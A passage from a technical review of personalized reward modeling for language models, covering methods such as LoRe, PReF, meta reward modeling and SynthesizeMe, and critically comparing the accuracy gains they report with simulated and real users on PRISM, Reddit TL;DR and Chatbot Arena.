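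Barreto and colleagues independently arrived at the same weighted sum, which they call a reward-feature model (RFM). They place no limits on the weights and train both the features and the network beneath them. They warn that with too many features, the model may split into a separate reward model for each rater, and little of what it has learned will carry over to a new user. They also tried adjusting a small network, with three or five hidden layers, along with the weights. With ten adaptation examples from each simulated user, the predictions were poor, probably because there were too many parameters to fit.

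### Learning the functions and choosing the questions

Learning the basis functions is harder than fitting one new user's weights, because the functions and the training users' weights are both unknown and the model multiplies them together. As a result, the penalty has many local minima. Many different sets of basis functions also give identical predictions. For example, doubling a basis function and halving everyone's weight for it changes no scores, and neither does mixing several functions together if the weights are adjusted to compensate.

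Shenfeld and colleagues address both problems in their method, PReF. They arrange the training choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. They then set starting values for the basis functions and the user weights with a singular value decomposition, which finds the few patterns that best reproduce the table. Training refines both with the Bradley-Terry formula and penalizes the squares of the user weights to keep them from growing too large. Results varied more between training runs when the researchers left out either the starting values or the penalty.

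The learned functions have no names, so Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest a label for each one based on the responses that scored highest and lowest on it. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which are close to the traits the researchers had given their simulated users. These labels are one possible reading of the data, because other sets of functions would predict the same choices.

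For a new user, PReF fits the weights by logistic regression with the same kind of penalty, and it also chooses which questions to ask. It keeps a matrix H that records how much the answers so far have revealed about each combination of weights. The next question is the pair whose vector of differences φ has the largest value of √(φᵀH⁻¹φ), which is the pair whose score difference is most uncertain. In the brevity and warmth example, all three choices trade one quality against the other, so if the weights could take any value, the most informative next question would be roughly a pair in which one response is both shorter and warmer. PReF can also steer a language model to write such a pair, so it doesn't have to find one among existing questions. Choosing questions this way took far fewer answers to reach the same performance as asking them at random.

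PReF's main weakness is that it needs several training users to judge the same pairs. If only one user judges each pair, the decomposition can't separate the effect of that person's taste on an unusual choice from the effect of the responses. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so their choices don't overlap. To use PRISM, Shenfeld and colleagues had language models simulate users and add 50 judgements for each prompt, so the basis functions in that experiment come largely from simulated tastes. LoRe and RFM don't need overlapping choices because they learn the functions directly from the text of the prompts and responses.

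### More raters or more choices from each?

A set of basis functions can miss tastes that no training user has, so it matters how many people take part. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between a model's average penalty on the training choices and its average penalty over the whole population. With a fixed number of raters, the bound never shrinks to zero, however many choices each one makes. As the number of raters grows, it does shrink to zero, even if each makes a single choice. Leaving out constants and a term that fades faster, the bound is proportional to

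√((A/n + B)/m)

where m is the number of raters and n the number of choices per rater. A measures how much the penalty varies among one rater's choices, and B how much the average penalty varies between raters. Collecting more choices per rater reduces only A/n.

Suppose A and B are equal, and 1,000 raters make ten choices each. Collecting unlimited further choices from the same raters would lower the bound by only 5%, whereas collecting the original total of 10,000 choices from 10,000 raters, one each, would lower it by 57%.

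Training a personalized model requires at least two choices per rater, one to infer the rater's tastes and another to test the result, even though the bound, taken literally, favours only one. Chidambaram and colleagues also prove that a single two-way choice per person can't reveal preference types. Barreto and colleagues can apply the bound to training and adaptation together only by assuming that each rater also supplies a separate set of adaptation examples. In practice, recruiting more raters makes sense once each has made enough choices to show some pattern.

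### Learning where to start

When a new user has made only three or four choices, the fitted weights depend heavily on noise. Cai and colleagues reran LoRe on PRISM and found it about one point less accurate for unseen users than a shared model. They attribute this to learning each person's weights from scratch. Their alternative, meta reward modeling, learns a starting point that needs only a small adjustment for each person.

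Training rehearses the arrival of new users. For each training user, the algorithm sets aside 10% of the choices as a support set and uses the rest as a query set. An inner loop begins at the common starting weights w₀ and takes one step that reduces the penalty on the support set:

w = w₀ − α × (gradient of the penalty at w₀)

The gradient gives the direction in which the penalty rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. An outer loop then measures how well the adjusted weights predict the query set and updates both w₀ and the basis functions to improve that prediction, so that both become suited to quick adjustment. For a real new user, the model adjusts the weights in one or a few gradient steps, using all the choices that user has supplied.

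In the brevity and warmth example, the full fit gave brevity a weight of 0.8. With α = 0.1, a single step from 0.5 reaches only 0.69, and a step from 0.7 reaches 0.76. The new user's weight therefore stays closer to the starting point than the full fit would put it. This helps if the starting point reflects what most people want and the three choices are partly noise, but it helps less if the user has very unusual tastes.

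To help users whose query choices the model still predicts badly, the outer loop gives them more influence. It multiplies each user's penalty L by 1/(1 + e^(−(L − τ)/γ)), where τ is a threshold and γ controls how sharply the influence changes around it. With γ = 0.5, as in the main experiments, a penalty 0.5 above the threshold gets a factor of 0.73, and one 0.5 below gets 0.27. A high penalty increases a user's influence whether it comes from unusual tastes or inconsistent choices. Cai and colleagues also updated the model with only two users at a time, so being "hard to predict" meant little more than being harder to predict than one other user.

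In tests on PRISM that removed one part of the method at a time, removing the learned starting point reduced accuracy for unseen users the most, from 64.9% to 63.1%. Removing only the extra emphasis on hard users reduced it to 64.5%. Training doesn't quite match the real task of adapting to a new user. In one of the tests on Reddit summaries, each seen user had 100 training choices, so the inner loop used ten, while a new user supplied 50.

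### Carrying uncertainty into the weights

LoRe and RFM produce a single set of weights for each user, which doesn't show whether it was estimated from two choices or fifty. PReF tracks uncertainty to choose its questions but scores responses with a single best estimate. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* describes variational reward factorization (VRF), which combines an encoder like VPL's with weighted basis functions.

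VRF's encoder turns each of the user's choices into a bell curve, with a mean and a variance for each dimension of a shared preference space. It then combines the curves, giving more weight to choices with smaller variances. If one choice has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.25, the second counts four times as much. The combined mean is (1 × 1 + 4 × 3)/5 = 2.6, and the combined variance is 1/5 = 0.2.

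Each basis reward function also has a bell curve in the same space. VRF measures the distance from the user's curve to each of these, using their means and spreads, and gives nearer functions larger weights. The weights are positive and sum to one. For a new user, VRF runs the encoder only once, which took 0.6 milliseconds after the language model had processed their choices. PAL, LoRe and PReF, which fit the weights step by step, took 83 to 114 milliseconds. The difference is negligible for one user, but for a million users processed one at a time, VRF would take about ten minutes and the other methods about 23 to 32 hours.

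VRF also makes its predictions more cautious when a user's weights are spread over functions that disagree. It treats the score difference between two responses as uncertain, with mean m and variance v:

m = Σₖ wₖΔₖ and v = Σₖ wₖ(Δₖ − m)²

Here Δₖ is the difference between the two responses on basis function k. The Bradley-Terry formula then uses m/√(1 + πv/8) in place of m. For the user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the responses in the new pair differed by +1 on brevity and −1 on warmth. This gives m = 0.6 and v = 0.64, and the predicted probability drops from 65% to 63%.

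The correction never changes the sign of m, so it can't change which response a given set of weights favours. It can affect accuracy only through training, where it weakens the influence of doubtful pairs. It directly improves the predicted probabilities. On PRISM, these differed from actual frequencies by an average of 2.7 percentage points for VRF and 8.4 for a shared model.

The combined variance in VRF depends only on the variances of the separate choices, so it doesn't reflect how much those choices conflict. Two choices with means of 1 and 3 produce the same combined variance as two with means of −10 and 10, if their separate variances match. Conflict can still affect the weights, because a combined mean that falls between several basis functions spreads the weights among them. But someone whose tastes are a stable blend of brevity and warmth gets the same cautious predictions as someone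 about whom the model has little information.

### Writing the profile in words

The profile can also be a text. SynthesizeMe, Ryan and colleagues' method, has a language model write one from the user's past choices, usually 5 to 15 of them. It first divides the choices into a training set and a validation set, and then works in three steps:

1. The language model reads a prompt and two responses from the training set, explains which response the user might prefer, and makes a prediction. SynthesizeMe discards the explanation if the prediction is wrong. It does this for ten random selections of training choices and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts the validation choices.
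2. The language model turns these explanations and the choices behind them into a persona, a short description of the user. An automatic optimizer has improved the instructions for this step using other people's data.
3. With the persona in its input, the language model goes through the training choices again. After ten more trials, SynthesizeMe keeps the set of examples that best predicts the validation choices.

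The persona and the examples then go into the prompt of a language model that judges new responses, or into the input of a trained reward model. Neither method requires fitting weights for the new user. The user can read the profile and object to it. A different language model can also use the profile. For example, personas written by a small Llama model also improved GPT-4o-mini's predictions.

Checking explanations against held-back choices is a weak test of why a user chose as they did when there are few choices to hold back. The median Chatbot Arena user in Ryan and colleagues' data had only seven pairs. If three of those pairs are used for validation, a set of explanations with no predictive value still has a one in eight chance of predicting all three correctly. If the ten trials were independent, the chance that at least one useless set would do so is 74%. An explanation can also lead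 to the right prediction for the wrong reason. For example, the model may infer that a user prefers short responses when the user rejected the longer one because it contained a mistake.

The examples seem to improve accuracy more than the persona does. On Chatbot Arena, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, accuracy was 56.7% with no profile, 53.7% with the persona alone and 62.0% with the examples alone. Using both also gave 62.0%. The margins of error are about four points, so the drop with the persona alone may be due to chance. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the persona alone appeared to raise accuracy from 53.7% to 57.4%. When Ryan and colleagues gave the profiles to a reward model already trained on the same kind of data, the improvements were too small to distinguish from chance.

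PRISM's participants wrote a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot, so the personas can be checked directly against those statements. Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each persona strongly matched its user's own statement. For personas written by the 70-billion-parameter model, it found a match 56% of the time. The rate was still 46% to 47% when the researchers paired personas with the statements of randomly chosen users. Much of what these personas contain would therefore fit other users about as well.

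## How large could the gains be, and how large are they with simulated users?

A personalized model can beat a perfect shared one only where users disagree, and only as far as each person's choices are predictable. A simple calculation from these two limits gives the maximum gain, which helps in judging reported gains.

### The ceiling on a shared model

If every user is perfectly consistent and a share z of them prefers the first of two responses, the best shared model is right for a share max(z, 1 − z) of users, and a perfectly personalized model is right for all of them. Personalization can therefore raise accuracy on that pair by at most min(z, 1 − z), the share of users in the minority.

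In a hypothetical population where 80% of prompts split users 90/10 and the other 20% split them 60/40, the best shared model scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%, so personalization could gain at most 16 points. Each kind of prompt contributes eight of those points, because the 60/40 prompts are a quarter as common but have a minority four times as large. A researcher who tested only on the 60/40 prompts would find a maximum gain of 40 points in the same population.

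People also sometimes choose against their own taste, perhaps because they are in a hurry or the responses are about equally good. If every user does this 10% of the time, even a perfect model of their tastes will match only 90% of their choices. On a 90/10 prompt, the shared model is right when a majority user follows their taste or a minority user goes against theirs, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. On a 60/40 prompt, it is right 58% of the time. In general, if users choose against their taste at a rate of e, the room for improvement is multiplied by 1 − 2e.

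| Slip rate | Best shared model | Model that knows every user's taste | Room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 84.0% | 100% | 16.0 points |
| 10% | 77.2% | 90% | 12.8 points |
| 20% | 70.4% | 80% | 9.6 points |
| 30% | 63.6% | 70% | 6.4 points |

The table assumes that we know how tastes divide, but researchers see only choices, some of which are slips, so they can easily overestimate the room for improvement. If the recorded choices in the example split 90/10 and 60/40 and the slip rate is 10%, slips alone explain the 90/10 splits. Only the 60/40 prompts then leave room for improvement. The room is 30 points on each of them (90% − 60%), but they make up only a fifth of the total, so the overall room is 6 points instead of 16.

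Slip rates are hard to measure because preference datasets rarely include two answers from the same person to the same question. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, suggest that human consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9, but they base this on reliability scores for surveys, which are not percentages of repeated choices. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, measured consistency more directly. They invited 530 PRISM participants back to talk to four chatbots side by side, then rate the conversations from 0 to 100 and rank them. The highest-rated conversation was also ranked first 68.8% of the time. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, averaged 0.57. Without ties, that means about 78% of pairs were in the same order. If slips are independent and equally common in ratings and rankings, the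 slip rate is about 12%. Participants gave both answers in the same session, so a repeat after several months might well show more slips.

### Disagreement in three datasets

Dong and colleagues define the room for personalization as the gap between a shared model's accuracy and the consistency of users' preferences. They compared three datasets in which it should differ a great deal:

- P-SOUPS, which takes its name from a method in *Personalized Soups* (2023), has simulated users with deliberately conflicting wishes. They differ over expertise, informativeness and style, and each of these has two opposite settings.
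- PersonalLLM, which Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) introduced in a paper of the same name, uses existing reward models as stand-ins for people. Dong and colleagues treated eight reward models as eight users.
- Reddit TL;DR contains real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Dong and colleagues kept the five annotators who had made the most choices.

The accuracy figures below are for seen users, with the largest training sets. The personalized model, designed by Li and colleagues, learns an embedding for each user ID.

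| | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | Reddit TL;DR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs on which any user disagrees | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Pairs on which at least 30% of users dissent | 98% | 16% | 27% |
| Users' agreement with the majority vote | 51–59% | 33–93% | 81–87% |
| Shared model's accuracy | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Personalized model's accuracy | 86% | 88% | 68% |
| Gain | 37 points | 14 points | 4 points |

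A shared model that always predicted the majority vote would be right for each user as often as that user agrees with the majority. On P-SOUPS that is at most 59% of the time, so the best shared model would do little better than guessing, and the possible gain from personalization is at least 41 percentage points for every user. On Reddit the possible gain is at most 19 points, even if annotators always choose according to their own tastes. If they do so 90% of the time, it is between 3 and 9 points.

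Datasets with more room for improvement show larger gains, and Dong and colleagues report a strong correlation between the two. But there are only three datasets, and the one with the smallest gain is also the only one with human inconsistency.

The share of strongly contested pairs predicts the gain poorly. Reddit TL;DR has a larger share than PersonalLLM, yet its gain is less than a third as large. On Reddit, all five annotators dissent about equally often, as they would if much of the disagreement were random. In PersonalLLM, one user dissents on two-thirds of the pairs. A user who departs from the majority that often is easy to predict once the model can identify the user. Also, the 30% threshold for a strongly contested pair requires at least two of five users to dissent on Reddit, but at least three of eight in PersonalLLM.

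Agreement with the majority also overstates how accurate a shared model could be, because each user's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people picking at random would each agree with the majority 69% of the time. Even so, the shared model's 64% accuracy on Reddit was probably some way below the best a shared model could achieve. Better predictions of what most annotators like might therefore raise accuracy there more than personalization did.

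Even when large gains are possible, a personalization method may not achieve them. Dong and colleagues found differences of up to 36% between methods where users strongly disagree. On P-SOUPS, a separate reward model for each user reached 80%, but VPL reached only 62% and GPO 51%. Putting the user's ID before the prompt gave 50%. The researchers tested new users only on PersonalLLM, where GPO did best, gaining 9 to 11 points over the shared model.

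### Users mixed from ten reward models

For the full version of PersonalLLM, Zollo and colleagues collected 10,402 open-ended prompts, had eight strong language models answer each one, and scored every response with ten reward models. Each simulated user is a set of ten weights that sum to one, and the user's score for a response is the weighted sum of the ten reward models' scores. Researchers can therefore create as many users as they want, each with a score for every response.

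The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which draws random shares that sum to one. Its parameter α controls how evenly each user's weight is spread across the reward models. When α is very small, nearly all of a user's weight falls on one reward model, so there are about ten types of user, while a large α gives every reward model a similar weight, so all users have nearly the same preferences.

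PersonalLLM's users disagree far more than users simulated by persona prompting, in which a model scores responses on behalf of a described person. The most popular of the eight responses won over a majority of PersonalLLM's users for only about half of the prompts, compared with close to 90% of prompts for 500 described personas.

Bose and colleagues used PersonalLLM to test LoRe, their method, which fits a few weights per user on shared basis reward functions. They trained on 45 choices from each of 1,000 seen users. A separate 1,000 unseen users supplied nine choices each. The accuracies below are for the unseen users on 1,000 new prompts.

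| Population | Shared model | VPL | PAL | LoRe | LoRe's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very diverse (α = 0.001) | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% | 6.9 points |
| Moderately diverse (α = 0.01) | 87.2% | 84.1% | 87.1% | 93.6% | 6.4 points |
| Near-uniform (α = 0.1) | 93.1% | 92.8% | 91.8% | 96.1% | 3.0 points |

LoRe roughly halved the shared model's errors for the very diverse users. Its gain was smaller for the near-uniform users, as the ceiling suggests, because a shared model leaves less to improve when users are alike. But even the near-uniform users rely mainly on one or two of the ten reward models. Two models drawn at random according to one user's weights are the same model 99% of the time on average at α = 0.001, 92% at α = 0.01 and 55% at α = 0.1, compared with 10% if the weights were equal. The populations at α = 0.001 and α = 0.01 are therefore very similar, which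 explains why their results are too.

VPL and PAL stayed close to the shared model or fell below it. Bose and colleagues attribute this to the large number of users, since both methods did better on Reddit summaries, which had only 20 seen users. Most of the improvement over an off-the-shelf reward model came from training a shared model on the simulated choices, rather than from personalization. For the very diverse users, the off-the-shelf model scored 76.1%, the shared training added 10.3 points, and LoRe added another 6.9.

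Xu and colleagues repeated the test with 100 seen and 100 unseen users and a newer underlying network. LoRe's gains were larger than in the original test, at 9.4, 9.2 and 5.0 points for the three populations, because the shared model's accuracy fell by four to six points while LoRe's fell by two to three. Their own method, PerSPL, also predicts which responses each user would like from an unjudged pool, and trains on the confident predictions. It gained 10.8, 11.3 and 6.5 points.

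Xu and colleagues also simulated users from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people scored responses on five qualities: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each simulated user gives the five scores different weights. For the more diverse population, LoRe reached 64.8%, the off-the-shelf reward model, with no training on these users, reached 62.6%, and the trained shared model reached 53.0%. Training one model on so many conflicting choices had made it worse, so LoRe gained 11.8 points over the trained shared model but only 2.2 over the best shared model available. For the less diverse population, the corresponding gains were 6.9 and 2.7 points.

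### Users with thirteen likes and dislikes

Barreto and colleagues built their simulated users from 13 properties that a program can measure in a response, such as its length, its number of adverbs and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each user either likes or dislikes each property, which allows 8,192 users. To compare two responses, a user adds up the liked properties for each, subtracts the disliked ones and picks the response with the higher total.

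In the standard setting, each user had a 70% chance of liking each of 13 properties, so two users disagreed on 42% of them on average. Barreto and colleagues trained RFM on 60 such users and tested it on 500 new ones. The model received only the choices and had to learn its own features. The shared model was 62.6% accurate. With only five choices from which to infer a new user's 13 likes and dislikes, RFM reached 58.9%, below the shared model. With ten choices it reached 70.5%, a gain of 7.9 points over the shared model. With 30 it reached 76.6%, though with a wide margin of error, and with 90 it reached 79.0%.

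As users became more alike, the shared model improved and the gain from personalization shrank. With at least 32 learned features, RFM's accuracy hardly depended on how much users disagreed. Barreto and colleagues also drew the training users and the new users from different populations. Both models became less accurate, but the shared model's accuracy fell much more, especially when the training users were evenly divided over each property, which left almost no average preference for a shared model to learn.

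Tastes like these have little to do with what usually makes a response good. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two language models from 2024, did no better than guessing when their prompt included ten of a user's choices. In another test, the simulated user chose responses only by helpfulness, as scored by GPT-4. Gemini correctly predicted 62.0% of those choices with ten examples and 63.4% with none, so it was probably applying a built-in standard of quality rather than learning from the examples. Real people's tastes presumably overlap with general quality much more than a liking for adverbs does. That overlap helps a shared model and leaves less for personalization to improve.

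### Why these gains are an upper guide

All the simulated users above would make the same choice if shown the same pair again. If real users had the same tastes but chose against them 12% of the time, the rate suggested by Kirk and colleagues' figures, LoRe's gain of 6.9 points would shrink to 5.2, even if the model learned their tastes equally well.

It probably wouldn't, because the choices it learns from also contain slips. In an experiment on PersonalLLM, Xu and colleagues flipped a fifth of the labels at random. A model with the same kind of user weights as LoRe was then 82.7% accurate for unseen users. LoRe reached 91% to 94% with clean labels, but in separate experiments, so the comparison is rough. The test choices must have been clean, since no model could be expected to exceed 80% if a fifth of them were randomly reversed. With the same noise in the test choices, a model that correctly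 predicted 82.7% of users' true preferences would score about 70%.

The simulated users also fit the models' assumptions unusually well. Zollo and colleagues construct each user as exactly the kind of weighted sum that LoRe fits, and Barreto and colleagues' users add and subtract 13 properties, which suits RFM's unrestricted weights. The models still have to learn the functions, but the users' tastes don't change with the subject or their mood. *PAFO* (2026) continues this practice with 100 users who are random mixes of ten reward models, and another 500 who each belong to one of five preference types, as a mixture model assumes.

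The nine choices in the LoRe test were also unusually informative, because Bose and colleagues stored each user's highest- and lowest-scoring response out of eight. There are 56 ways to pick a best and a worst from eight responses, compared with two outcomes for an ordinary pair. To provide the same information, a real user would have to read eight responses for each of the nine choices. Selecting pairs this way also helps the shared model, because one user's favourite is seldom another's last choice, so the net effect on the gain is unclear.

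Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their simulated users closely resemble people. They liken the users to the artificial tasks on which researchers develop image recognition. When they checked the simulated population against American opinion surveys, its spread of answers was closer to the public's than that of any language model in an earlier study. But a population can have a realistic spread of opinions even if none of its members behaves like a real person.

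Barreto and colleagues suggest that using reward models as simulated users could make the gain look too small, because each one learned from many people's pooled choices, which averages out some of the differences between those people. They trained RFM on all but one of a set of reward models and tested it on the one left out, which isn't necessarily a mix of the others. With 50 choices for adaptation, RFM matched or beat the shared model in most cases. But they kept only the pairs on which at least three reward models disagreed with the majority, so the gains would be smaller over all pairs. If real people differ much more than reward models do, that could raise the gain by more than their inconsistency lowers it. Treating the simulated gain as an "upper guide" is therefore a judgement that inconsistency has the stronger effect, which simulations alone can't confirm.

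Simulating users with a language model could easily understate the gain. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants, using the person's demographics and own statements, and found the simulated users far more alike than the real ones. The simulated users reproduced the chatbots' overall popularity with a correlation of at least 0.98, but GPT-4o was much worse at predicting individual preferences. Given a participant's four conversations, it picked that person's favourite 40.1% of the time, against 25% for guessing and 68.8% for the person's own ratings. When it held the conversations itself, the figure was 32.3%. GPT-4o also ranked the model trained on everyone's pooled choices above the personalized one when judging the participants' conversations, while the participants slightly preferred the personalized one.

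## How large are the gains with real people?

In the best-controlled experiments, the gain for unseen real users is about one percentage point. Other experiments on the same data report gains of six or ten points. Much of the difference comes from how well each team trained its shared model, and part remains unexplained.

### Three datasets of real choices

To test personalization, researchers need several choices from each person and a record of who made each choice. Most of the evidence comes from three datasets that meet both conditions.

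PRISM contains 8,011 live conversations between about 1,500 participants and 21 language models. It focuses on values and controversial opinions, where you would expect people to want different things from a chatbot. Most participants started five or six conversations. At each turn they rated several responses from 1 to 100, and researchers turn these ratings into pairs. For example, four responses rated 90, 85, 60 and 20 give six possible pairs. Ryan and colleagues drop pairs whose ratings differ by less than 10%, so they would keep five of these. The pairs overlap, since the response rated 20 loses three comparisons because of a single low rating. The median participant in their version of the data has 22 pairs, which contain much less information than 22 separate choices would.

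Reddit TL;DR dates from a 2020 project that trained language models to summarize. Each item contains a Reddit post, two summaries, a worker's choice between them and the worker's ID. Only 40 workers made at least 50 choices, but those 40 made about 4,000 each on average. They judged summaries of other people's posts as a job, so they may have had less reason to follow their own tastes than someone who wanted an answer to their own question.

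Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own prompts. The release that Ryan and colleagues used has 33,000 conversations from 13,383 people, or about 2.5 per person, so most people have too few to be useful here. Ryan and colleagues kept 131 people, and Xu and colleagues, who required at least 25 training choices per person, kept 38.

### The reported gains

The table shows accuracy for unseen users, using networks of about 8 billion parameters. The "filtered" data come from PersonalRewardBench, a set of disputed pairs that Ryan and colleagues selected from PRISM and Chatbot Arena. On TL;DR, each seen user supplied 100 choices and each unseen user supplied 50.

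| Data | Experiment | Personalized model | Shared | Personalized | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | Bose and colleagues | LoRe | 61.0 ± 1.2 | 71.0 ± 1.0 | +10.0 |
| PRISM | Cai and colleagues | LoRe | 64.2 ± 0.6 | 63.1 ± 0.8 | −1.1 |
| PRISM | Cai and colleagues | Meta reward modeling | 64.2 ± 0.6 | 64.9 ± 0.4 | +0.7 |
| PRISM, filtered | Ryan and colleagues | Shared model plus written profile | 64.3 ± 1.7 | 62.7 ± 1.7 | −1.6 |
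| PRISM, filtered | Zhang and colleagues | P-GenRM | 63.3 ± 0.6 | 65.3 ± 0.6 | +2.0 |
| TL;DR | Bose and colleagues | LoRe | 60.0 ± 1.2 | 66.2 ± 1.2 | +6.2 |
| TL;DR | Cai and colleagues | LoRe | 67.8 ± 0.8 | 68.6 ± 1.2 | +0.8 |
| TL;DR | Cai and colleagues | Meta reward modeling | 67.8 ± 0.8 | 69.0 ± 0.8 | +1.2 |
| TL;DR | Xu and colleagues | LoRe | 64.3 ± 3.8 | 68.4 ± 0.4 | +4.1 |
| TL;DR | Xu and colleagues | Meta reward modeling | 64.3 ± 3.8 | 69.8 ± 0.6 | +5.5 |
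| TL;DR | Xu and colleagues | PerSPL | 64.3 ± 3.8 | 70.1 ± 0.6 | +5.8 |
| Arena, filtered | Ryan and colleagues | Shared model plus written profile | 68.3 ± 5.5 | 69.7 ± 5.3 | +1.4 |
| Arena, filtered | Zhang and colleagues | P-GenRM | 67.2 ± 2.1 | 72.7 ± 1.9 | +5.5 |
| Arena, frequent users | Xu and colleagues | LoRe | 78.1 ± 3.0 | 78.4 ± 2.1 | +0.3 |
| Arena, frequent users | Xu and colleagues | Meta reward modeling | 78.1 ± 3.0 | 77.2 ± 1.6 | −0.9 |
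| Arena, frequent users | Xu and colleagues | PerSPL | 78.1 ± 3.0 | 81.0 ± 2.4 | +2.9 |

The margins measure different things. Ryan and colleagues give 95% intervals, and Zhang and colleagues give standard errors over five runs. Bose and colleagues and Cai and colleagues give standard deviations over 20 random divisions of the users, and Xu and colleagues give them over five. Those divisions reshuffle the same people, so these standard deviations don't show how much the results would change with different people.

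### Shared models on PersonalRewardBench

Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench by keeping only people with at least five pairs, then prompts that GPT-4o-mini classified as suitable for personalization, and finally pairs on which five language-model judges strongly disagreed. This left 1,338 pairs from Chatbot Arena and 16,705 from 723 PRISM participants.

Fine-tuned shared models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters scored 62% to 64% on PRISM and 68% to 71% on Chatbot Arena. The three existing personalized methods tested, GPO, VPL and PAL, scored lower, at 54% to 58% on PRISM and 54% to 61% on Chatbot Arena.

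The shared models did better in this comparison, but they also had far more training data. They learned from the unfiltered datasets, while the personalized methods learned from the filtered data, which had only 23 training users for Chatbot Arena and 280 for PRISM. The unfiltered data included the test users' earlier choices, so those users weren't strictly unseen, but a handful of choices among thousands can't have mattered much.

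Cai and colleagues later compared the same methods on equal amounts of PRISM data, without the filter for disagreement. None was more accurate for unseen users than the shared model, which scored 64.2%. GPO also scored 64.2%, VPL 64.0% and PAL 61.4%. Unequal training probably explains nearly all of GPO's and VPL's deficit on PersonalRewardBench's PRISM pairs, and most of PAL's.

Keeping only the pairs that language models disagree about should favour personalization if those pairs divide people by taste. But the models may also disagree because two responses are about equally good, in which case people's choices will be close to random. The shared models scored 68% to 71% on Chatbot Arena, which shows that people still had a good deal in common on pairs that had split the judges.

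Ryan and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which they fine-tuned the reward model again with SynthesizeMe's written profiles in its input. They tried profiles with and without examples of the user's choices, on two datasets and at three model sizes, for 12 comparisons. The profile raised accuracy in four, lowered it in seven and made no difference in one. The average change was −0.3 points, and the largest improvement was 1.4 points, on Chatbot Arena. The percentages for that dataset are consistent with a test set of 284 pairs, so the improvement amounts to four more pairs predicted correctly.

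This comparison may understate how much the profiles help, because the model had little training on them. Most people in the unfiltered data had made too few choices for SynthesizeMe to write a profile, so only 18% of the Chatbot Arena training entries and 59% of the PRISM entries included one.

Profiles helped language models more when they hadn't been trained as reward models on these datasets. Ryan and colleagues gave profiles to seven such models from the Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, and all seven improved on PRISM, by 0.5 to 2.8 points. But the best of them, GPT-4o-mini, reached 58.9%, while the 8-billion-parameter shared model, fine-tuned on what PRISM participants generally liked, reached 64.3% with no information about the individual.

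### LoRe's ten-point gain

LoRe has the largest gain in the table, ten points on PRISM with fewer than four examples per new user. When Cai and colleagues reran LoRe, its accuracy was 7.9 points lower than originally reported and the shared model's was 3.2 points higher, so the gain became a loss of 1.1 points.

The two experiments have almost the same design. Both teams removed participants with fewer than six conversations, leaving 1,286 people in one experiment and 1,287 in the other, and divided the users and their data the same way. Both repeated the test over 20 random splits, using features from the reward model Skywork-Reward.

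The two teams' results differ even before training. The off-the-shelf Skywork-Reward model scored 57.3% for unseen PRISM users in Bose and colleagues' experiment and 59.5% in Cai and colleagues'. On TL;DR, the figures were 57.3% and 62.6%. Training settings can't explain this, so the teams must have used different versions of the model, formatted the text differently or tested on different pairs. But any of these would affect LoRe and the shared model alike, so they don't readily explain a ten-point gap between the two.

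The original results also show an odd gap between seen and unseen users. LoRe scored 71.0% for both groups, but every other method did worse for unseen users, by 3.0 points for the shared model, 6.4 for VPL and 11.8 for PAL. Even the off-the-shelf model did 1.5 points worse, although it had learned from neither group and should have scored about the same for both over 20 random splits. In the rerun, no method's accuracy differed by more than 0.6 points between the groups.

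PRISM participants agree with one another enough for a shared model to reach 61% to 64%. A further ten-point gain from four choices is possible, but those noisy choices would have to reveal a great deal about the participants' remaining differences. In the earlier example with two equally common types, three choices were enough for an 11-point gain, but those types had opposite tastes on every pair, which held the shared model to 50%.

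Cai and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy with the original figures. They were promoting a rival method and may have tuned LoRe less carefully than its developers did. However, a version of their own model that learns each user's weights separately, much as LoRe does, also scored 63.1%. The fine-tuned shared models in the other PRISM experiments scored between 62% and 64%, close to Cai and colleagues' 64.2%. The highest PRISM score from any other team is 68.1%, for a version of P-GenRM that combines 24 scorings of each response, though it was tested on filtered pairs. The ten-point gain is best treated as unconfirmed until someone finds the cause of the discrepancy.

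### Personalization beside ordinary fine-tuning

Meta reward modeling, which learns a common starting point for every user's weights, was the most accurate method in Cai and colleagues' own comparison. For unseen PRISM users, it scored 64.9% with features from the older of two Skywork networks and 65.2% with the newer one. The shared model, which appears to use the older network as most of the methods do, scored 64.2%, so the like-for-like gain is 0.7 points. The extra 0.3 points from the newer network can't be credited to personalization, because that network was already 0.6 points better off the shelf and there is no shared model on it for comparison.

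Fine-tuning a shared model on PRISM choices raised pairwise accuracy by 4.7 points, from 59.5% to 64.2%. Personalization then added another 0.7 points.

The 0.7-point gain is small but probably not due to lucky splits. Over 20 repetitions, the standard deviation was 0.4 points for meta reward modeling and 0.6 for the shared model. But part of the gain may come from how Cai and colleagues train the model rather than from personalization. They used two basis reward functions and report only a slight improvement over using one. A model with one function is in practice a shared model, because adjusting a user's weight multiplies all the scores by the same number, which can't change the ranking of two responses unless the weight turns negative.

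On TL;DR with 100 choices per seen user, fine-tuning a shared model added 5.2 points to the off-the-shelf score of 62.6%, and meta reward modeling added another 1.2. With 150 choices per seen user, meta reward modeling's gain was 1.3 points. LoRe gained 0.8 and 0.6 points in the two settings, and PAL lost 1.9 and 1.5. For unseen users, the changes from GPO, VPL and SynthesizeMe ranged from −1.9 to +0.4 points, although Cai and colleagues describe these methods' gains on this dataset as clear. All of these methods had standard deviations of at least a point.

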